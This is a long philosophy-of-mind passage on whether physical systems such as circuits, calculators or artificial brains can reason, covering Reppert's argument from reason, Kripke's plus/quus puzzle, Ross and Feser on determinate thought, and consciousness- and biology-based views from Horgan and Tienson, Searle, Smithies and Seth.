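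Suppose a pair of wires can carry one letter. The wires are at 0 and 5 volts for p, 5 and 0 for q, and 5 and 5 for r. If both are at 0, the pair is blank. One pair holds the first premise. Two more pairs hold the second premise, one for the letter after "if" and one for the letter after "then". A comparator checks whether the first premise has the same voltages as the letter after "if". If it does, a gate opens and the voltages of the letter after "then" pass to the output. If not, the output stays blank.

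An engineer gives it "p" and "if p then q", and the output is q. She can explain this by voltages: the first pair was at 0 and 5, so was the "if" pair, the comparator therefore opened the gate, and the 5 and 0 on the "then" pair reached the output. She can also explain it by logic, since the circuit had "p" and "if p then q", and q follows from them. To test whether the logical form made any difference, she can change the premises:

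| First premise | Second premise | Output |
|---|---|---|
| p | if p then q | q |
| r | if p then q | blank |
| q | if p then q | blank |
| p | if r then q | blank |
| r | if r then p | p |

The circuit produces a letter only when that letter follows by this rule, so in the third row it does not commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If she keeps the form but changes the physical details, for example by using 4.8 volts instead of 5 or by rebuilding the device with water pipes and valves, the first row still gives q. A faulty circuit with its output stuck at 5 and 0 would also give q in the first row, but it would give q in every other row too. The working circuit's output therefore depends on the form of the premises, unlike the faulty circuit's, though both obey the same physical laws.

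The circuit shows that, where logical form is concerned, step 3 of Reppert's argument does not follow from step 2. Physics has no term for "if", but the circuit's output still depends on what comes after that word. The circuit isn't a reasoner, since it has no beliefs and cannot consider what follows from a premise.

An engineer arranged the circuit, as Reppert can point out, and that explains how it came to respond to logical form, but it now does so without her. If the same parts had come together by chance in the Gobi desert, the same voltages would produce every row of the table. The circuit's sensitivity to form is structural in Reppert's sense, like the roundness of the peg.

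His objection about meaning still applies, because nothing in the desert would make 0 and 5 volts stand for p, or make p a sentence about rain. Searle's Chinese Room raises the same difficulty about symbols and understanding. James Ross goes further, denying that physical facts could determine which rule the circuit follows.

Reppert also uses the point about convention to argue against functionalism. He argues that if any material at all could fill a mental role, structure must be irrelevant to the role, and the role must be a matter of convention. He compares this to a chess player replacing a lost pawn with a button or a half-eaten carrot. But a carrot can stand in for a pawn only because the players move it. Nobody moves the letters in the circuit, and the circuit would not work with a carrot in place of the comparator. Functionalists allow many materials, but only if the parts affect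 one another in the right way.

### Whether meaning does any work

The voltages in the circuit seem to explain its output completely, so there may be nothing left for the logic or the meaning to explain. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into a general problem about mental causes, the *exclusion problem*. Suppose a woman reaches for an umbrella because she believes it is raining. Her arm's movement also has a sufficient physical cause in her brain. If the belief is distinct from that physical cause, either it did nothing or the movement had two sufficient causes, as a man's death does when two marksmen shoot him through the heart at the same moment. It is hard to believe that every action has two sufficient causes.

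Reppert uses a related criticism that Kim made of Donald Davidson. Davidson held that every mental event is a physical event but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Kim replied that an event's causal powers would then depend wholly on its physical description, and that its being a thought would make no difference to what it caused. Reppert compares this with properties that depend on convention. A baseball from one of Sandy Koufax's famous games may be worth more than another ball, but it doesn't break a window any differently.

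One answer is that the belief and the physical cause are the same thing. If a particular act of understanding is a particular event in the brain, they cannot be competing causes. This answer is compatible with multiple realisation, because it does not require every instance of a belief to have the same physical make-up. But Kim's question to Davidson arises again, since the event might have its effects only because of its physical properties.

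A better answer is that a cause should be what makes the difference to whether the effect happens. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and now pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so redness is the better explanation. Likewise, the circuit's output depends on whether two patterns match, not on whether a wire is at 5 volts or 4.8. If this answer works, the physical explanation doesn't make the logical one redundant.

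Another objection to the exclusion argument is that it would also imply that hearts do not pump blood by virtue of being hearts. Kim tried to limit its scope by claiming that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack, as a ten-kilogram stone does. Reppert would reject the assumption that physical causes are always sufficient. On his view, a soul could affect the brain, but then some events in the brain would lack a complete physical explanation.

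The second answer works better for form than for meaning. After the soft-drink machine was shipped to Panama, its states were about a different coin, though it worked exactly as before. If the meaning of a thought also depends partly on things outside the head, it is harder to see how meaning could affect what happens inside. Fodor holds that meaning doesn't have to act directly, because a well-made mind keeps form and meaning matched.

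One of Reppert's critics argues in *The Argument from Reason* (The Secular Frontier, 2011) that reasoning may not need meaning at all. If all flombs are bloops and all bloops are shimbs, then all flombs are shimbs, and anyone can see this without knowing what a flomb is. But they still have to understand "all" and "if", so the example shows only that someone can reason without knowing what some of the words mean. In *Microphysicalism and Rationality*, Van Dyk (2020) finds Hasker's and Reppert's versions of the argument incomplete at best, but defends another version as plausibly sound.

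### Whether a brain can understand logic

Reppert and the philosopher Keith Parsons have argued about this since they were students together in the 1970s. In The Secular Frontier's *Can Brains Think?*, Parsons says their disagreement often comes down to whether a brain can *understand* logic. Both accept that a physical system can *do* logic, as the circuit does.

Parsons reads Reppert as arguing that physical causes determine whatever a brain does, so the laws of logic, which are not physical and cause nothing, cannot be why anyone reaches a conclusion. Parsons agrees that the laws themselves cause nothing. But he holds that *grasping* a law is a physical act of the brain, and that this act can cause a belief just as other physical events can. When he reasons by modus tollens (if p then q; not q; so not p), he says, his recognition that the form is valid causes him to draw the conclusion.

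He compares this to opera singing. An aria is an abstract pattern of words and sounds, but Renée Fleming performs it with her lungs and larynx, and nobody thinks the performance needs anything non-physical. Similarly, Einstein used his brain to grasp something abstract when he thought that E = mc².

This would deal with the causal problem if grasping could be a physical act, but Reppert doubts that it can. In his 1998 paper, he asks how a physical state could be the perception of a logical connection. Physical states could have been otherwise, and he does not see how causal contact with particular objects could teach anyone that a contradiction cannot be true anywhere. In *Victor Reppert on What Governs Reason* (2009), he adds that a reasoner must recognise that the rule behind his inference is correct.

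A gramophone can also produce the aria without understanding a word, so the aria does not settle the matter. Parsons has shown how understanding could have effects if it were physical, but not what makes a brain event an act of understanding. Reppert also raises a real difficulty. Nobody can yet explain how a brain grasps logic, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Neurons and silicon

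None of the premises of the argument from reason is specific to chips, though the argument is sometimes tempting to use against artificial brains because engineers can trace every step in a chip to a physical cause. If sufficient physical causes rule out reasoning, they also rule it out in neurons. Someone who thinks human brains are wholly physical therefore cannot use the argument against an artificial brain without giving up their own claim to reason. Lewis wrote that the trouble with atoms was that they are, presumably, irrational, not that they are material.

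Reppert avoids this result for human beings because he thinks they may have souls that perceive logical truths. If so, neurons don't do the reasoning, and a repair implant that took over from some of them would not obviously interfere with it. The argument from reason does not establish whether a person whose brain was replaced would keep their soul, or whether a being built with an artificial brain would ever have one.

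The fact that reasoning beings designed an artificial brain cannot count against it either. Lewis and Reppert both believe that human reason comes from a rational creator, and Lewis says that reason is none the worse for depending on another reason. They could still insist that God gave people souls, while engineers only arrange parts. Their objection would then be that the artificial brain has no soul, and it would apply equally to a soulless brain made of living cells.

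## The argument that no physical process follows a definite rule

A circuit that derives "q" from "p" and "if p then q" seems to follow a rule of logic, even if it doesn't understand the letters. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), the philosopher James Ross argued that no circuit follows such a rule, and that a purely physical brain wouldn't either. He concluded that human reasoning cannot be wholly physical. His argument adapts an example that Saul Kripke invented for another purpose.

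### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. When a friend asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic tells her the answer should have been 5, because she has always used "plus" to mean an operation called "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
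|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum she did before today fits both operations, so no one can tell from her past answers which one she meant. In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), the philosopher Edward Feser explains why the obvious replies fail. Most people have added numbers above 57, but everyone has some limit they have never passed, and the sceptic can make the operations differ only above that limit. She may remember thinking "I mean plus, not quus", but the sceptic can ask what "plus" meant in that thought. He can raise the same doubt about any other word, and about what she means now.

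The sceptic claims that no fact makes her mean plus and not quus, not just that her meaning is hard to discover. Kripke says that even an omniscient God could find no such fact. The "sceptical solution" that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein accepts this conclusion but still allows people to say that she means addition, as long as she uses "plus" in a way that her community counts as adding.

### Ross's argument

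Ross thinks the sceptic is right about physical things and wrong about thought. His argument has two premises:

1. Some thinking has one definite logical or mathematical form, and has it in each single case.
2. No physical process has one such form to the exclusion of others that are incompatible with it.
3. So that thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Suppose a woman reasons, "If it is Tuesday, the market is open. It is Tuesday. So the market is open." This is modus ponens, which is valid because no argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion. Ross argues that her reasoning must fully have that form on this one occasion. If nothing settled whether she was using modus ponens or some form that fits these sentences but fails for others, her reasoning would not be valid, even though the market is open. She need not be able to follow every argument of that form. Some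 have premises that are too long for her to remember or are in a language she doesn't know, but Ross treats these limits as accidents that don't affect the form of her reasoning.

He says the same about arithmetic. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. A device could give the right outputs without adding, by fetching the answer to each sum in an envelope and handing it over unopened. The ferry machine with its stored replies is a device of this kind.

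Ross supports the second premise with a version of quus. A calculator gives a finite number of answers before it wears out. Some operation matches all of them and differs from addition only at numbers the calculator never reaches, just as many different curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph. A longer run of answers would not help, because the machine cannot do both everything it does and everything it might have done instead. For Ross, the list of answers only illustrates the problem, and he claims that even the most detailed description of the mechanism would leave open which operation it performs. He extends this to nature in general. A falling stone fits the textbook law of falling bodies, but it also fits rival laws that differ only in cases that never arise.

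### Why Ross says that machines never add

Kripke's sceptic would say that there is no fact of the matter about whether a calculator is adding or "quadding". Ross draws the stronger conclusion that it is doing neither, so a calculator that shows 125 for 68 + 57 has not added. He argues that adding means carrying out addition and not some incompatible operation, so a process that doesn't determine which of the two it carries out cannot be a case of either.

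Ross says that the machine "adds the way puppets walk". A puppet's legs move like a walker's, but only because the puppeteer moves them. Ross also mentions flight simulators, which do train pilots, even though nobody leaves the ground. He accepts that calculators may be more reliable than people, so his point is only that a process can produce the results of adding without being adding. Anyone can see what the puppet and the simulator lack, but the calculator lacks only a definite form, and the comparisons do not help to show that human adding has one.

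Feser describes Ross's view more mildly, saying that the calculator does add, but because of the intentions of its designers and users, not because of its physical properties alone. The physicist Robert Oerter (2013), in *What Does Ross Say*, objects that Ross wrote "the machine never adds". Oerter is right about the text, but Feser's version is easier to defend because it is consistent with the ordinary claim that calculators add.

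### An adder with eight digits

A small adding circuit makes the dispute more concrete. It stores each number as eight binary digits, so the largest number it can hold is 255. If someone enters 200 and 100, the digits combine like this:

| Number | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
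| 300 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total needs a ninth binary digit, worth 256, but the circuit has room for only eight. Those eight digits represent 44, so the circuit returns 44.

One could say that the circuit adds only up to a limit, and so gets 32,640 of its 65,536 possible sums wrong, nearly half. One could also say that it does arithmetic on a dial with 256 positions, where 44 is the right answer, just as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The same wiring could be used in a shop's till, where 44 would be an error, or in a device that turns a platform through 256 positions, where it would be correct. As with the soft-drink machine in Panama, the users seem to determine what counts as a mistake.

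The circuit's behaviour also fits equally well with rules that give different answers for numbers it cannot hold. "Add, and subtract 256 if the total is above 255" gives the same answers as the dial for every pair the circuit can take. For 300 and 300, however, the dial gives 88 and the subtraction rule gives 344.

*More on Ross and indeterminacy* describes a smaller adder that shows an error mark when the total is 8 or more, and calls it natural to say that the circuit agrees with addition over a limited range. It asks for an incompatible function that the circuit also satisfies. One answer is an operation that equals addition for totals below 8 and gives 5 for all others, which matches every number the circuit produces. In a guest post on Oerter's blog, Richard Wein accepts this kind of result. He says that a calculator carries out both addition and a quus-like operation that differs from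 addition only beyond the calculator's largest number, and he finds this unremarkable.

Suppose a clerk adds a long column of figures in her head, loses track of what she has carried, and gets 44 instead of 300. Most people would say she was adding and made a mistake. Ross agrees, because he thinks even a mistake can show that someone can add. In *Ross's Double Standard*, Oerter (2013) complains that Ross excuses a person's actual errors but counts a machine's merely possible errors against it. Ross could reply that the clerk's answer is an error only because she was following a definite rule, whereas the machine never had one.

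A less mysterious difference between them is that the clerk can correct herself. If one of her figures was 200, she may notice that 44 is too small and start again on paper, whereas nothing in the circuit responds to the lost digit. But engineers could add a detector for the ninth digit and more room to store the result. If the clerk counts as adding because she can correct herself, a machine could have that ability too. The sceptic would then ask whether the clerk and the machine are correcting their answers to fit addition or an operation that differs from addition only at some enormous number.

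### Whether the argument applies to people

Oerter at first argued that Ross's reasoning would also show that people cannot add. Someone watching a woman called Hilda do sums sees only a limited number of answers, which fit plus and quus equally well. If that shows that a calculator isn't adding, it should also show that Hilda isn't.

Feser responded by setting out the argument in more detail:

1. All formal thinking, such as logic and arithmetic, is determinate.
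2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.
4. Machines are purely physical.
5. So machines do not engage in formal thinking.
6. People do engage in formal thinking.
7. So people are not purely physical.

Both sides agree that a calculator is purely physical, but they disagree about whether Hilda is. Oerter could conclude that she cannot add only by assuming that she is purely physical, which is the point in dispute. He accepted this and withdrew the objection on 5 November 2013.

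He was right to withdraw it, but a physicalist who is more confident that Hilda is physical than that her thinking is determinate in Ross's sense can still reject either the first or the second premise.

Kripke's sceptic also poses a problem for Ross, because his doubts apply to the mind as well as to behaviour. Feser replies that the sceptic shows only that sensations and mental images cannot fix a meaning. A person's mental picture of a figure with 1,000 sides looks much like a picture of a circle, yet she can think about the figure precisely. Feser therefore separates concepts from images. An ink mark has a shape of its own and might have meant something else, but Feser holds that a concept has no nature apart from what it is about, so the sceptic cannot claim that the same concept might have meant something else.

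Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of this kind, and called it "desperate" because it leaves the nature of the state mysterious. Feser answers that a mystery is better than an incoherent denial that anyone means anything. A physicalist might agree, and ask why a brain cannot be in such a state. Feser would answer that physical states always have some nature besides their meaning. This is a substantial claim about matter that the quus example does not prove.

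### Whether people think in pure forms

Wein rejects the first premise. Mathematical functions are abstract, whereas the processes people use to square numbers are messy and fallible, and often an answer just comes to mind without any rule. He sees no reason why such processes should need a "pure form", and calling them "simulated squaring" would change only their name. He also suspects a regress, because if people square numbers by thinking of a definition in terms of multiplying, they would then need a definition of multiplying, and so on.

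Ross thinks that denying that people ever really add or use modus ponens has extremely damaging consequences. None of their arguments would be valid, including any argument for physicalism, and the success of mathematics would be hard to explain. He also thinks the denial refutes itself. To deny that people add, someone must know exactly what adding is, which requires at least one thought of the definite kind that she says people never have.

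The philosopher Peter Dillard replied that whether one sentence in a formal language follows from others has nothing to do with facts about human thinking. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, answers that modus ponens could be valid even if nobody had ever used it, and that the question is whether people's thoughts ever conform to such logical relations.

Dillard also suggested that people count as meaning the same thing if their remarks do not provoke puzzled looks in one another. Feser points out that a valid argument can puzzle beginners in logic, such as "Either 2 and 2 make 5 or the sky is blue; 2 and 2 do not make 5; so the sky is blue." The same beginners may nod at an invalid argument, such as "Rain wets the streets; the streets are wet; so it must be raining." The sceptic can also ask what a nod means. These examples are effective against the idea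 that other people's reactions make reasoning valid.

The charge of self-refutation is strong against anyone who says that thoughts have no definite content. It is weaker against Wein, who does not deny that people do what they call adding, only that they need a form that settles every possible case in advance to do it. On his view, someone who can state and use a short definition of addition can discuss it, even if her brain could never handle most numbers.

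Ross may also be confusing a thought with what it is about. Robert Pasnau accused Thomas Aquinas of a similar mistake, which he called the "content fallacy". The process of thinking about a perfectly definite function may not itself be perfectly definite, just as a thought about a red sports car is not red. Feser replies that Ross does not infer that thinking is determinate from what it is about, but argues separately that it must be determinate for reasoning to be valid. This answers the charge of fallacy, but Ross still relies on the claim about validity that Wein rejects.

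### What the physical facts settle

Another reply is that a machine's causal structure settles which function it carries out. *More on the Ross/Feser argument (2013)* objects that Ross never considers how the calculator is built. An engineer who traces the wiring of the eight-digit adder can predict that it would return 44 for 200 plus 100. Researchers can likewise examine the steps a language model takes to add numbers, as well as its answers.

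Oerter distinguishes two sets of facts that might be supposed to determine a machine's function. If Ross means the facts people know about the machine, these do leave its future outputs open, but only because people don't know enough. If he means all the physical facts, then, quantum effects aside, they fix what the machine would do with any input, including inputs it never receives. In philosophical terms, the machine has a *disposition* to give a certain output for each input, and these dispositions determine its function.

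Kripke's answer, which Feser adopts, concerns malfunctions. Suppose a wire in a calculator burns out after ten years, and the calculator then shows 5 for every sum. Most people would call it a broken adding machine. Someone who had wanted a machine that adds for ten years and then shows 5 would say it had worked perfectly. Someone with a complete physical description of the machine could predict the burnt wire and every 5, but could not tell from the description whether the machine was broken.

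Oerter accepts that a computer with a faulty part, described in enough detail, is computing something like quus. This keeps its function determinate, but the machine can then never make a mistake, because whatever it does is part of its function. Likewise, if the clerk's function includes her tendency to forget what she has carried, then 44 was the right answer for her. One could count only what she would do in good conditions, but would then have to say which conditions are good without simply choosing those in which she adds correctly.

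Dillard offered logic gates as a counterexample, since there seems to be a definite physical difference between an and-gate and an or-gate. Feser again replies that only the designer's intentions settle whether a gate is working or malfunctioning. Another difficulty is that the same device can count as either gate, depending on which voltage stands for "true". *Computation in Context (2024)* describes a "simple mapping account", on which a physical system carries out a computation if one can group its states into types and match them with the states of the computation. Suppose a gate's output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts, and otherwise at 0. If 5 volts stands for "true", it is an and-gate. If 0 volts stands for "true", its output is true whenever at least one input is true, so it is an or-gate.

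But the new labels don't change any causal relation in the gate. A functionalist can say that the pattern of causes is definite, whatever labels anyone uses. However, the pattern doesn't supply the meaning of "true" or a standard for calling an output wrong.

Perhaps natural selection supplies such a standard for living brains. Feser discusses Hilary Putnam's example of a state in a dog's brain that evolved because it helped dogs to get meat. The state would work just as well if it stood for anything that looks, smells and tastes like meat, including a convincing vegetable substitute. Selection therefore does not settle whether a dog that eats the substitute has made a mistake. Selection leaves some fine distinctions like this open, but it still rules out many interpretations, such as that the state stands for trees. Brian Leftow suggested that the brain and its surroundings together might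 fix what a thought is about. Feser answers that the surroundings are physical too, so the same question about malfunctions arises for the larger system.

Dillard later objected that Ross has shown only a limit on knowledge. He imagines "schmitosis", a process that is just like ordinary cell division for a vast number of divisions, after which the new cells get an entirely different set of chromosomes. All the divisions so far might fit both descriptions, yet nobody concludes that ordinary cell division is non-physical. Feser replies that his argument concerns the indeterminacy of meaning, and that thought has meaning whereas cell division does not. This is a reasonable defence of his own version, but it fits less well with Ross's, which also applies to falling stones. If a process can be definite enough to count as cell division without having a "pure form", a physicalist can ask why a brain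 process could not be definite enough to count as adding.

The physical facts can therefore determine what a system does and would do, which is more than Ross allows. Critics have not shown as clearly how those facts determine what it *should* do, but that problem applies to a clerk with an ordinary brain as much as to a calculator.

### What neuroscience could show

Feser argues that thinking can be partly immaterial and still be impaired by brain damage. He and Ross belong to the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, in which physical processes are normally necessary for human thought but not sufficient for it. Aquinas observed that damage to a bodily organ can stop a man from understanding things he previously knew.

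Feser compares a thought to the meaning of a sentence. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" have the same meaning, so that meaning cannot be identical with either set of marks. But people normally need some sentence to convey it, and damage to the marks can make the sentence unreadable. Similarly, Feser argues, brain processes supply the images and words through which a person thinks. He regards the brain activity and the intellectual activity as two aspects of a single event.

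He also considers Paul Churchland's *Plato's Camera* (2012), which describes understanding in terms of patterns of activity in populations of neurons and compares these patterns to maps. Feser is willing to grant that the brain contains such maps. But the lines of a road map don't determine whether an inch stands for one mile or ten, and a printed scale would also need interpretation. Churchland's maps would therefore be in the same category as mental images, which Feser already counts as physical.

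This makes the view compatible with the evidence but very hard to test. Feser says that no discovery in neuroscience could refute it. If a patient lost the ability to add after a stroke and then received an implant, Feser and a physicalist would expect the same recovery. If she could add again, Feser could say that the device had restored the physical medium of her thinking, while a physicalist could say that it had restored the thinking itself.

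### The four cases

A repair implant poses no special difficulty for Ross. He argues against the theory that thoughts are "no more than" physical, but allows that human thoughts may be at least physically realised. A chip that stores premises in place of damaged tissue takes over a function that was already physical. Even a chip that helps someone move from premises to conclusion would replace tissue that, on his view, was never sufficient for the inference.

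Ross would deny that an answer implant calculates whether the bridge will hold, however reliable it is. The engineer can still have the definite thought that the bridge will hold, but he has not inferred it, which the Taking Condition also implies.

The argument doesn't settle whether a person whose brain was replaced with artificial parts would go on reasoning. If the argument is right, neither the artificial parts nor the neurons they replaced could give her thoughts their definite form. If something immaterial did so before, the question is whether it would continue to do so with a different medium. Feser might doubt that it would, since he holds that the parts of a living thing have an organic unity that the parts of an artefact lack, and that people impose an artefact's functions from outside. This distinction between organisms and artefacts is an extra premise that the quus example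 doesn't support.

If Ross is right, a purely physical artificial brain could only simulate reasoning. But Feser's fourth step, that machines are purely physical, is uncontroversial only for machines such as calculators. Applying it to an artificial brain that seemed to think would assume part of what is in dispute, much as Oerter did when he assumed that Hilda was purely physical. If such a being did engage in formal thinking, the first three steps would imply that it was not purely physical either. Ross is certain that people add because he takes himself to know this from his own case, but nobody has that kind of access to an artificial brain or to another person's thoughts. Feser treats this as the problem of other minds, which he thinks is no harder for Ross than for anyone else.

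Ross applies his second premise to brain states as well as to circuits, and says that no function among them is definite enough to count as adding. By his argument, a purely physical brain could not add, whether it was grown from living cells or made of chips.

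## Whether reasoning needs consciousness or a living body

Ross's argument applies equally to neurons and silicon, but two other claims would distinguish between them. One is that thoughts are about things only because someone experiences those thoughts, so a brain without experience would have no premises to reason from. The other is that only living things have minds. Most defenders of these claims want to explain experience, and few say that an unconscious or lifeless thing could not reason. A sceptic about artificial brains needs a further premise to reach that conclusion.

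### Whether thoughts get their content from experience

Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject both halves of "separatism", the view of many philosophers that sensations such as pains and itches feel like something but aren't about anything, while beliefs are about things but don't feel like anything. They hold that sensory experience is about something, since someone who sees a red pen sees the red as belonging to an object at a certain place in the room. They also hold that there is something it is like to think that rabbits have tails, and that wondering whether rabbits have tails feels different.

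They support the second point with ambiguous sentences. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be a complaint about relatives who visit or about having to visit them. Someone who switches from one reading to the other hears the same sounds but has a different experience. Horgan and Tienson also answer the objection that the difference lies only in the words and images that accompany a thought. They reply that a man in a workshop can reach for a tool in a cabinet, aware that it is there, while he uses words only for a conversation about something else.

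Horgan and Tienson conclude that there is *phenomenal intentionality*, a kind of aboutness that experience alone determines. They ask the reader to imagine a being whose experiences have always exactly matched the reader's, and to assume nothing else about it. It might be a brain in a vat that receives false signals. When the reader sees a picture hanging crooked, this duplicate has the same experience, which is accurate only if there is a picture in front of it and the picture is crooked. The duplicate's experience therefore has content even if there is no picture. Horgan and Tienson add that the duplicate can reason about causes and form scientific theories. They therefore hold that the right experiences are enough for reasoning, which leaves open whether reasoning needs them.

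Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object that this would require experience and content to vary together, which nobody has established and which they find especially doubtful for thoughts that go beyond perception. The sentence about relatives shows that a change in meaning can come with a change in experience, but the new meaning might cause the new experience. The difficulty is greater with plus and quus. Horgan and Tienson, who cite Ross's 1992 paper approvingly, think that different thoughts feel different, but it is hard to believe that meaning "plus" feels different from meaning "quus".

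A sceptic about artificial brains needs the converse claim, that *nothing* has content without experience. Kriegel (2013) describes this as a limiting case of the theory and attributes it to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. Horgan and Tienson come close to this claim. They argue that a thought refers to Bill Clinton only if he fits what the thinker's experience presupposes about him, which suggests that a machine without experience could not refer to him. However, they reach this view by describing how conscious people think, and something else might determine what the states of a different kind of being refer to.

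Even the strongest version of the view that reasoning needs consciousness rules out silicon only if silicon cannot have experiences, which Horgan and Tienson don't claim. They say it seems inexplicable why any brain process comes with the experience it does. If nobody can explain that connection, it is a poor reason to confine experience to neurons.

### Unconscious beliefs and inferences

If content requires experience, it is hard to explain how people can hold beliefs they aren't currently thinking about. The man who woke up and inferred that the streets were wet believed while asleep that rain wets streets. Searle answered in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that an unconscious state is mental only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious.

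Searle's argument starts from the fact that people think of things in one way and not another. A man may want water without wanting H2O, because he doesn't know they are the same. Searle held that while the desire is unconscious, nothing in the man's neurons or behaviour makes it a desire for one and not the other. In his view, it counts as a desire for water because it can produce a conscious desire for water. He concluded that brain processes that could never become conscious are not mental at all, even if they produce clever results.

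A repair implant that stores the information that it rained last night can produce a conscious thought about rain, so under this principle its state could count as an unconscious belief. The same state could not count as one in a brain that never had any experiences.

Functionalists can reply that a desire for water and a desire for H2O have different causal roles even when they are unconscious. If the man knows no chemistry, a desire for water sends him to the tap, while a desire for H2O might send him to ask a chemist where to find some. Searle would say that such patterns always allow more than one interpretation. The question is then whether physical causes can give a desire one definite meaning, which is as hard to explain for neurons as for chips.

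Pelczar applies the functionalist account to a robot. If someone believes that voles are mammals, and the robot's artificial brain has the same input-output properties as her brain, the robot believes it too. On this account, experience is no part of the belief.

Unconscious inference also gives some reason to doubt that reasoning needs experience. Boghossian says that the cyclist who wakes up knowing that her friend will cancel may just have an intuition, which her earlier beliefs caused but did not justify. Smithies replies that she can wake up with this knowledge only if her earlier beliefs were knowledge too. If she had only guessed that her friend hates rain, she would not know that he would cancel. This is a good reply, and it suggests that someone can reason without any conscious steps.

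The cyclist example does not show that a being with no experiences at all could reason. The cyclist can bring her reasons to mind when she wakes up, and Smithies thinks this ability may be what makes them hers. An artificial brain might be able to retrieve, report and check its premises, but if it had no experiences, it could not bring them to consciousness in his sense.

### Consciousness and justification

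In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), Smithies argues that unconscious beings cannot form justified beliefs and so cannot know anything. One of his examples is blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess what is there far better than chance. Smithies holds that the visual information in such a patient's brain does not justify a belief about an object there, because she has no experience of it. Reliabilists would disagree, as they do about Mr Truetemp.

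Even if Smithies is right, his conclusion is about good reasons. It rules out reasoning by an unconscious being only with the further premise that *a being that cannot have justified beliefs cannot reason*. The gambler who thinks that black is due has no justification for his conclusion, but he has still reasoned. One could answer that the gambler has many other beliefs that are justified, whereas an unconscious being would have none.

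But people can also reason from assumptions they don't believe. A mathematician who assumes there is a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction, doesn't need to justify the assumption, only to see what follows from it. If an unconscious brain's states had content, it might be able to do the same. It would never have a reason to accept a premise, which is a severe limitation, but it could still reason by working out what followed from any premise.

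### Biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a link between experience and life. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he uses the term "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Searle introduced the term for his own view that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's biology.

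Seth begins with the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions are about the body's condition and serve mainly to control it. For example, a person's blood pressure rises for a moment when she stands up, which stops her from fainting. Seth suggests that emotions and moods depend on these bodily predictions, and that the brain's ability to predict may have evolved mainly to keep the body alive.

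Seth then extends the idea to single cells. Living cells, including neurons, continually rebuild their own parts, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but doesn't make itself. He cites research suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, the same electrical pulse may both carry a signal and help keep the cell healthy, and there may be no clear line between what the brain computes and what its cells do to survive.

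Seth says these arguments are about consciousness. He classes reasoning as an aspect of intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do. He thinks simulating intelligence can be more like simulating chess than simulating rain. A computer that simulates chess well enough does play a version of chess, but a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. He also says some forms of intelligence may depend on biological processes that no computer could simulate well enough. That would limit what machines can achieve, but it wouldn't show that they never reason.

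Seth's concession gives defenders of artificial brains only limited support. If intelligence is only a matter of turning inputs into suitable outputs, then the ferry machine that looks up its replies has some intelligence too. Seth allows that machines could get the right answers, but their reasoning could still be only apparent.

Biological naturalism counts against artificial reasoners only if reasoning requires experience. Its claim about life could also be too strong. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, and Seth himself allows that life need not be based on carbon.

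### Metabolism

Metabolism is the chemistry by which a living thing uses energy and raw materials to keep itself in order. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith argues that metabolism helps explain how a physical thing can have experiences. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions.

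Godfrey-Smith uses this picture to answer Leibniz, who said that if a thinking machine were as large as a mill, a visitor inside it would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain perception. He replies that the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill. This is a reason to distrust Leibniz's intuition about brains, but it doesn't show that a machine more like a mill could never think.

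A bacterium senses its surroundings and switches genes on and off through chains of reactions that one can describe with "and", "or" and "not". Godfrey-Smith calls this "proto-cognitive" because it helps keep the bacterium alive. He says a collection of "ands and if-thens" with no metabolic point would be "a different sort of thing". The circuit that derives q from "p" and "if p then q" has no metabolic point.

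A process doesn't have to help keep the reasoner alive to count as reasoning, and Godfrey-Smith doesn't say that it does. A proof that there is no largest prime number keeps nobody alive, and a hunger striker may reason her way to refusing food. A more cautious view would require only that the reasoner be the kind of thing that keeps itself alive. This avoids the counterexamples, but someone would have to explain what keeping oneself alive has to do with drawing a conclusion from premises. In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) argues that metabolism doesn't explain experience either.

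In a later talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Godfrey-Smith puts more weight on the large-scale electrical rhythms of nervous systems. He describes an experiment in which fruit flies saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates. The flies usually attended to the large one. When the experimenters activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the small object more attractive, the flies became more likely to attend to it. A faster rhythm that the flies' brains produced themselves then synchronized with the small object's flicker.

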